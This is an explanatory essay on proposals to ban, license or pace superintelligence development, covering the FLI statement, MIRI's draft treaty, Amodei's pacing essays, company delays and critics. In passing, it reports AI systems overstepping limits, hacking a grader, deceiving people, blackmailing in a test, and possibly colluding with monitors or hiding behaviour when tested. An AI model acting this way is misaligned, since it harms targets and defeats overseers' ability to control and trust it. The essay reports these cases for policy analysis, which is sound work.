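The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. It sets no date for lifting the prohibition.

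Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with five Nobel laureates. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists people who rarely sign anything together: the conservative commentator Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and the evangelical leader and early Trump supporter Johnnie Moore. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed by November, and the total later passed 71,000.

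They did not all sign for the reasons in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Tegmark described their motives in a late 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). He said that Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, Bannon feared that American workers would end up living on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. Someone who doubts that AI will develop alien goals could therefore still sign the statement, and even Soares would have worded it differently.

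In Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's account of the launch, Russell says the call is not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". He describes it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause extinction.

Critics complained that nobody could enforce a text this vague. Tegmark said he had left it vague on purpose, and that reformers had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thinks superintelligence is much harder to define than child labour. He described a system that solves most outstanding problems in mathematics, reasons about law better than any lawyer and speeds up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030, thought it could be harmless, and feared that a statutory ban would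 prohibit it.

### How the proposals differ

People who want to wait disagree about what to stop and what would allow work to resume.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months |
| Statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
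| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above a set amount of computation, and some research | An amendment that the US and China both accept |
| Tegmark's licensing scheme | Any powerful system whose maker cannot show that it is safe | Approval by independent experts, one system at a time |

A six-month pause can end before any safety problems are solved. Some researchers were already tying restrictions to safety in 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes a draft treaty modelled partly on those against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The paper discusses banning the most powerful systems until experts and policymakers are confident that developers can build them safely.

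MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the most detailed proposal, a treaty that would begin with the United States and China and that other countries would join later. Software is hard to monitor, so inspectors would watch the chips, which only a few companies can make. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site. Developers would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors for training runs above 10²² arithmetic operations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be banned. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would let people build the same system with fewer chips.

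The limit in MIRI's proposed treaty goes well beyond a ban on superintelligence. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, over ten times the limit, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed 10²⁵. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the October statement as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence. If the sceptics were right that none was close, he wrote, any reasonable version would barely affect AI development for the next few years. Support for the statement is therefore weak evidence of support for a treaty like MIRI's.

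MIRI thinks rules in America and a few allied countries cannot be enough, so it would not be satisfied by a national ban such as the one in the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It sees a possible first step in an "off switch", its term for the monitoring, legal powers and plans governments would need to shut down frontier projects. Governments could prepare these before agreeing on whether to use them, and people who oppose a full ban might want them for smaller emergencies.

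Tegmark wants companies to move as fast as they can on controllable tools, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but not to build superintelligence until someone knows how to control it. He would rather have it safely in 20 years than rush to build it in three. The plan is attractive, but it depends on being able to distinguish tools from superintelligence as the tools improve. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a system that carries out long projects well needs the same persistence that would make a superintelligence dangerous, so a company could move towards superintelligence just by improving the tools it sells.

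### What "until it is safe" could mean

Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for a proof that superintelligence is safe, although Ball objected to waiting until it is "proven safe". In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the book's website, they point out that a proof applies to a mathematical description of a machine, and the real machine may differ. In one known attack, a program rapidly switches the memory cells on either side of a protected cell, which changes the protected cell without writing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares approve of taking justified risks, but think the risk of building superintelligence is nowhere near justified.

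The October statement makes scientific consensus its test, and MIRI makes it a minimum condition. It is unclear who would count as a scientist and how many dissenters would be too many. A more serious problem is raised by a claim Kraus quotes from Yudkowsky and Soares online, that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions to alignment are right. If that remained true, scientists could agree on a wrong one. MIRI hopes that after a long delay, perhaps several generations of researchers, the field would understand far better how training shapes a mind. Agreement would then be meaningful evidence, but it would come very late.

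Tegmark would require developers to get a licence, much as a company needs approval before it can sell a drug. They would have to show in numbers that the risks were acceptably small, and experts with no money at stake would judge the evidence. He says that the builders of a nuclear reactor must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. He also cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but few in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it. That history supports his argument better than his mistaken claim that the drug caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs.

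Ball doubts the comparison works. Aviation regulators check that a plane's engines and other parts meet known standards, he says, and do not ask the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. A general-purpose AI has no comparable list of parts and uses. Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown partly because they know how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has figures like that for an AI takeover. Ball also expects the regulator's job to grow, because once an agency can block AI models, people whose jobs or profits are threatened by a model will press the agency to block it.

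Ball and Tegmark disagree more about the danger than about policy. Ball put his p(doom) at around 0.01%, and Tegmark put his above 90% if AI remains unregulated. Yet Tegmark said he would gladly start with a single rule requiring companies to make a quantitative case that a model will not overthrow the US government. Ball said he would oppose a law that made the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry about the results.

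A controllable superintelligence might still be unsafe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power such a system would confer, including the power to make terrible weapons more easily. An AI that did exactly what its owner asked would pass a test of alignment, but the owner could still use it to kill millions of people. Bengio seems to have had this in mind when he signed the statement, since he asked for systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use".

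### How well the argument stands up

Reviewers disagreed about the book. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, found its claims credible but hoped they were wrong. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker called the authors earnest but mistaken. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thought the book was less coherent than their earlier writing and relied on premises they had not fully explained. Kraus concluded that the authors had not proved their case and that sceptics had not refuted it.

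Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack the premise about goals. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that evolution is a poor model for AI training because it could shape brains only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every weight in a model directly. They think training is closer to how a child learns. A child who grows up among people who all condemn lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They add that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail in a test or a chatbot's antisemitic outburst, looks human rather than alien.

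*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* responds to this kind of objection with an analogy. An actress could learn to predict what every drunk in a bar will say without getting drunk, and being drunk would make her worse at it. Likewise, a model that learns to predict millions of people need not resemble any of them. The analogy shows that a model can sound human without thinking like one, but not that models actually are this way. Companies also train a model further to play one particular character, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave it to others to argue that this changes how the model thinks. It is fair to demand that argument from someone who wants to build a superintelligence, but the demand does less to support an estimate of over 90%. A humanlike AI might not be safe either, since Barnett and colleagues point out that Hitler was human, and the AI would have superhuman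 power.

Their complaint about evidence is harder to answer. If friendly behaviour is only a mask and bad behaviour confirms the theory, it is hard to see what behaviour by today's systems could count against it. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office means to poison everyone. But we trust the colleague because of long experience with other people, and nobody has any experience with superintelligence. In the hacks and escapes of summer 2026, AI systems overstepped the limits their makers had set, but that is very different from plotting to kill everyone, so these cases do not settle the matter.

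Other critics accept that an AI may end up with the wrong goals but expect people to have time to notice. Barnett and colleagues argue that there is a wide range between a helpless AI and an all-powerful one. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. They say OpenAI made its models far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. Kraus adds that Sable succeeds partly because nobody in its world tests it properly, regulates AI or suspects that a machine started the plague. People could also strengthen each obstacle that Sable gets past, for example by improving security at biological laboratories. Cheaper AI models could watch the strongest ones for signs of scheming.

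Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an unfriendly AI will kill people once it is powerful enough, however slowly it gets there, and that AI guards might side with the AI they are guarding. Even if progress is slow, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, so there will still be a first critical try. But slow progress makes it more likely that slightly weaker systems will fail in similar ways, where people can see the failure and survive it. That advantage disappears if those systems can tell when they are being tested and hide what they would do otherwise. OpenAI's success with its chatbots is encouraging, but it came while people could still judge most of the answers.

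Another worry is that the conditions for lifting a ban might never be met. Yampolskiy argues in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* that the control problem has no solution, partly because nobody can reliably predict what a superintelligence would do, even if they knew its goals. If he is right, a ban that lasts until superintelligence is safe would be permanent. Ball thinks researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building large parts of one, which a ban would forbid.

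MIRI's treaty partly answers Ball's point. Its technical body could authorise special training runs for safety research and test new models in secure conditions, and its members would review the agreement every three years. Critics on LessWrong said that the plan still lacked an exit. A commenter under *New report* replied that it creates a body with the power to change the rules. But that body would still have to decide what counts as safe enough, and either Washington or Beijing could block any major change indefinitely. Supporters can say that if control is impossible, AGI should never be built. They would then have to defend giving up its benefits for good rather than delaying them.

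Ball's greatest fear is concentrated power. If a ban lasts only until someone shows that superintelligence is safe, some group must be allowed to do that research, and it then has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. He imagines a small elite that controls the means of violence, a protected middle class below it, and a large underclass with little say over anything. According to Mowshowitz, the word "until" worried Ball, who would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. Kokotajlo was surprised, since he had assumed the word was there to win over people like Ball.

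Alexander asked Ball why this would be worse than doing nothing. Others pointed out that governments ban many dangerous technologies without creating a tyranny. Both sides can cite MIRI's text. Any member could leave after a year's notice, and the governing council could act only by unanimous consent. But the council would at first consist of two governments, which would oversee every large cluster of AI chips in the countries that joined, restrict what researchers there could work on, and keep the details of safety tests secret by default. As a last resort, members could attack a site where someone was building superintelligence.

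Power could also become concentrated without a ban. Ball himself told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he worries about dangerous imbalances if AI companies become worth $50 trillion. Which danger is greater depends on how hard alignment is. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody who builds a superintelligence will control it, so a monopoly on building one would not give its holder that power. If alignment turns out to be easy, the group with permission to build one could gain more power than any government has ever had, and Ball's objection would be strongest.

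## The case for building it at a controlled pace

Ball opposes a ban partly because he thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. The heads of the leading AI companies cannot give that reason, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They are building the technology anyway, and Amodei defends that choice in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon's thread, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed on 30 November.

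### Why build something dangerous

Amodei starts from the premise that somebody will build powerful AI whatever one careful company does. If Anthropic refused, he argues, humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian governments would get the technology first. He had said much the same in January, when Mowshowitz criticised him in *On The Adolescence of Technology* for treating it as settled that others would go ahead. The premise is plausible if one company stops alone, but much less relevant if governments make every company stop.

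If somebody is going to build AGI, Amodei would rather have careful developers in the lead than careless ones. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", meaning that Anthropic sets an example competitors feel pressure to match. He denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. A rival has publicly followed Anthropic at least once. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

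Amodei admits that a company that leads also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this harm outweighs the benefit of leading. In his view, even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, so its example does not make rivals safe, while the competition makes them faster. He also points to Amodei's concession in a footnote that a company in second place can still influence others, though less strongly, which makes it harder to justify being first.

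Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how training goes right and wrong. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

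This argument explains how someone could consistently oppose a pause in 2023 and favour slowing down in 2026, but it is weaker as a reason to keep building. If the existing models are a gold mine, researchers could study them for years without training stronger ones. The need for frontier models justifies having built today's, but Amodei has to rely on competition and the benefits of AI to justify building the next ones.

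Two developments persuaded Amodei that the industry was moving too fast. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had told them to attack, sacrificed individual members for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that a stronger group with the same faults could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

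Amodei therefore wants developers to slow down together but not to stop. He asks for outside evaluators in every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then whatever agreement is possible with authoritarian governments. In November he still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains how the company would find that out. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that bound everyone, including China, because "infeasible" and "undesirable" are separate objections and only the first depends on what rivals do.

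### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, discussed pacing before Amodei's essays did and soon had more than 1,200 signatories. They said that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research.

The letter's signatories asked the US government only to help develop the means to carry out a slowdown, though people have often described the letter as a call for one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was the letter's cleverest feature, since people could sign it without agreeing that the time to slow down had come, or even on what the danger was. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how much some signatories' views differed. Amodei and Pachocki of OpenAI signed. So did Danny Sawyer of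 Google, who thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take, and hoped they would not become excessive.

*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of a slowdown. Altman said in a podcast that the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to adjust. Meta declined to comment, although its AI division's chief scientist had signed the employees' call.

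### What the companies did

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its CEO, Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it will wait longer if neither is good enough by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others.

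Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to keep people involved in a process that AI might otherwise run by itself, with each model building the next before anyone has examined it.

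OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month.

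Shelving a model protects the public from that model, but developers can keep making stronger ones in the meantime. Anthropic's delay is closer to what Amodei means by pacing, but it is much harder for outsiders to confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Its author still believes that something was postponed, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors on 26 October, before its shares began trading, and a false disclosure would carry legal risk.

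### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The group models how AI speeds up AI research and uses the model to compare when milestones arrive with and without a given measure. Because the possible dates are widely spread, the forecasters report the median difference. The estimated effect of Anthropic's delay is small mainly because research continues while the training run waits. Staff can keep looking for better methods with existing models and apply them in January. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model indicates. According to UA.News'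 *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei also concedes that smaller experiments are continuing but expects them to make up for only part of the lost time.

Part of the disagreement arises because Amodei's figure measures how much ground Anthropic loses to its competitors, while Lifland's measures how much time the world gains. A delay can badly hurt a company's competitive position without helping anyone else very much. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, which six weeks of work might do even if it barely delays the arrival of dangerous AI.

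The forecasters expect more from the waiting periods, because a company would have to observe one after every new model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They found that the shorter wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Research would again continue during the wait, using the best AI model already cleared for it, which would be only slightly worse than the one on hold. All these figures rest on one forecasting model, made by people who expect very fast progress. In November,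 in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027. But if the figures are even roughly right, Amodei's proposed law would provide about four months of the "extra year or two" he hopes for.

### The race as a game

A simple game shows why it is hard for a company to slow down as much as its leaders think wise. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table lists A's result first and B's second, using invented numbers where higher is better.

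| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by both slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what the employees meant by competitive pressure.

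Now suppose that A and B agree to slow down, and that inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a violation early enough for the other side to start racing too. A side that cheats and is caught ends up in an ordinary race, worth 1, while one that escapes detection gets 4. Cheating is then worth 1.6 on average (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4), less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. With these payoffs, any chance of detection above one in three is enough to make cheating the worse choice. If winning alone were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need to catch more than about 78% of violations, so the more decisive people think superintelligence will be, the better the inspections have to be.

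Inspections keep an agreement going but do not get it started. If A is sure that B will race, A still does better by racing, since slowing down would bring it only 0.8 even with inspections. In June Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would never slow down. That may well be true, but a conditional promise is a reasonable first move in this game if someone can check whether the condition has been met.

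Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the table leaves out the main danger, that the winner dies along with everyone else. If racing against a developer who has slowed down brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a catastrophe counts as −10, then racing is worth 2.6 (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10), and A would rather slow down too, even without inspectors. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 3.86, and A would race. Whether a halt could hold therefore depends partly on how dangerous each side believes the technology to be, and convincing a rival of the danger can partly replace inspecting its data centres.

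### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are hard to hide because the chips that the MIRI treaty would count sit in buildings that draw as much power as a town and show up on satellite images. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, and harder still to know whether a small team has found a way to get the same result with fewer chips.

Evaluators inside a company can see more. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised them building passes, company laptops and about as much access as its own risk teams have. They can publish their findings without Anthropic editing them, though the company may black out passages that are sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Mowshowitz says the arrangement has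 since fallen short of the promise, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets from the evaluators. Even a well-placed evaluator would find some cases hard to judge under the 14-day rule, since a better way to understand a model may also help improve it.

People who want to slow AI development disagree about what to measure. Amodei would have an agency block any model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for these thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. This would hold back harmless research as well as dangerous research, but an inspector could check it without deciding whether a model was safe, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

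Pachocki has proposed a middle course, with common limits on models' perplexity until researchers reach certain milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. He acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses progress made after pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that companies could cheat. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly.

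Companies that wanted to slow down together would also run into antitrust law. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less or hold back products. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers for conspiring to delay anti-pollution equipment, and they settled that year. AI companies would have a better motive, but a private agreement to delay the next generation of models would look similar. Amodei says only that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He is keener on shared safety standards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him urging companies to draw these up voluntarily while legislators are still at work. A law that imposed the same wait on everyone would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

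### Whether China would have to agree

American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei responds that American developers should slow down only as far as their lead allows, and that Washington should protect the lead by keeping advanced chips away from China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of his November essay in which he says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He wants a year or two of extra time, which is longer than that lead.

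But China might slow down too, even without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which the think tank IFP estimates should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP attributes the smaller actual gap to distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

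That conclusion depends on China continuing to copy American models. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest from its models by 90 to 99%. If the reduction lasts, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

Lifland thinks no plausible lead is long enough to make the risk very small. He expects that to take many years, and so to require an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it was serious, and then negotiate. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In the game above, this means slowing down first to convince the other side that an agreement is possible. Amodei is less willing to take the risk of slowing down first, and he has been sceptical that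 a global agreement is within reach.

The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described his September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, and Alberto says Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The essay asks for both joint restraint and tighter export controls, which makes it easy to charge that American warnings are a cover for holding China back. Chip controls might make China more willing to bargain, or they might convince its leaders that the safety argument is a pretext.

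By November, though, people close to the Chinese leadership were voicing similar fears. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China's leaders see the danger purely as an American invention. In the game, a shared fear of catastrophe makes restraint easier.

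The American and Chinese governments have also begun to talk. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not let either inspect the other's data centres. Trump has also rejected a slowdown.

### Whether careful people should stay

Coxon had already rejected the idea that careful developers should lead when he complained that people at Anthropic trusted nobody else to be responsible. Their reasoning is flawed because every company can use it. OpenAI's founders acted partly out of distrust of Google, and Anthropic's out of distrust of OpenAI. Both companies have done important safety research, but they also became leading competitors in the race that had worried their founders.

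In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to resign. The obvious objection, which applies Amodei's argument to individual employees, is that if the careful ones resign, the careless will train the models. An alignment researcher who stays can work on unreleased systems and object before anyone deploys them. How much this helps depends on whether managers listen, and outsiders have little evidence about that beyond what the companies choose to publish.

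Amodei's account of recruitment also partly supports Bengio. If companies change their practices because of what a few job candidates tell them, they should also respond when experienced staff leave and say why. Some of those who left would still work on safety. Amodei's plan needs outside evaluators who know how a frontier company operates, and he names METR, Benton's new employer, as an example.

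## The case that AI will change society gradually

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, expect AI to transform the economy over decades because society takes so long to change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they also argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Amodei wants companies to slow down because he thinks AI is advancing faster than people can make it safe, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than he supposes.

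By "normal," Narayanan and Kapoor mean something like electricity or the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that the word does not mean mundane or predictable. They also say they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people that summer, since their argument for slow change does not depend on any model being weak.

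### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to a changed economy into stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides on their essay, and the limits come from the essay itself.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Computing power, cost, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
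| Products | An AI code editor | Costly errors, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms, retraining staff and changing rules |

The second stage is slow wherever mistakes do serious damage. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let them drive in harder conditions, where they collected better data. This process took more than two decades because developers couldn't let early versions crash millions of times.

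"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main example of the later stages. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners who switched to it gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing people differently.

Faster research might not change much if AI still spreads slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a new kind of AI takes two years to invent, three to turn into products and fifteen to spread through the economy. If invention became ten times faster, the whole process would take 18.2 years instead of 20. If building products became ten times faster too, it would still take 15.5 years.

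Evidence about adoption is mixed. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market release, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a chatbot costs far less than a computer did, and that many of those adults may hardly use it. Businesses have been slower to benefit. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which only 37% said AI contributed to their organizations' operating profits.

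Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, helped organise the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers. He thinks the historical comparison may fail because steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. New firms could make change this fast. Electrification was slow partly because owners had old factories to rebuild, whereas a company that starts out with AI doing most of the work has nothing to rebuild. If such companies took customers from established ones, the economy could change before the established ones adapted. Hospitals and power stations would probably still change slowly.

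### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the usual idea of superintelligence is coherent. They think the property that matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans gained power through tools and knowledge, with little change in their brains, and they see AI as another such tool. A machine easily beats a person at chess, where fast calculation decides the game, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like that. In most tasks, they expect people using AI to do about as well as any AI could alone.

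They would therefore focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power. Engineers can give a system access only to what its task requires, record what it does, make its actions reversible, and use simpler programs to monitor it. MIRI doubts that these measures could contain a superintelligence, which is why it puts so much weight on the system's goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the paper-clip story by arguing that companies test machines on minor jobs before trusting them with important ones. If someone sent a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the clips, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. This is a good answer to fears of a clumsy machine, but a much weaker one to MIRI's fear of a machine that behaves well in order to be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and note that developers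 can examine a model's internals with help from other AI. But developers still understand those internals poorly.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The paper argues that estimates of AI risk are too poorly grounded to justify restricting people's freedom, because they are based on neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model. The asteroid fits this argument poorly, though, because it would have been reasonable to prepare for an impact while the measurements were still coming in, and nobody has an instrument that could settle the question about AI so quickly.

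### Why they prefer resilience to prohibition

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would make it harder for people or AI systems to do great damage, instead of trying to keep dangerous AI from existing. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people who find flaws in public software, and help hospitals, schools and power grids test their defences.

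Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026) argues that restrictions on AI would fail. Nuclear controls work, at great cost, partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck for AI. The techniques are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Delaying a dangerous capability by a few months would help only if defenders used the time. Keeping it out of reach for longer would take ever more intrusive controls on who may publish or build what.

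MIRI's draft treaty is based on the opposite claim, that advanced chips are a bottleneck because so few companies can make them. Chips seem easier to control than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, at least for the largest training runs. Their argument gets stronger as training requires fewer chips, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. MIRI partly concedes this, since its draft would also restrict research into more efficient training.

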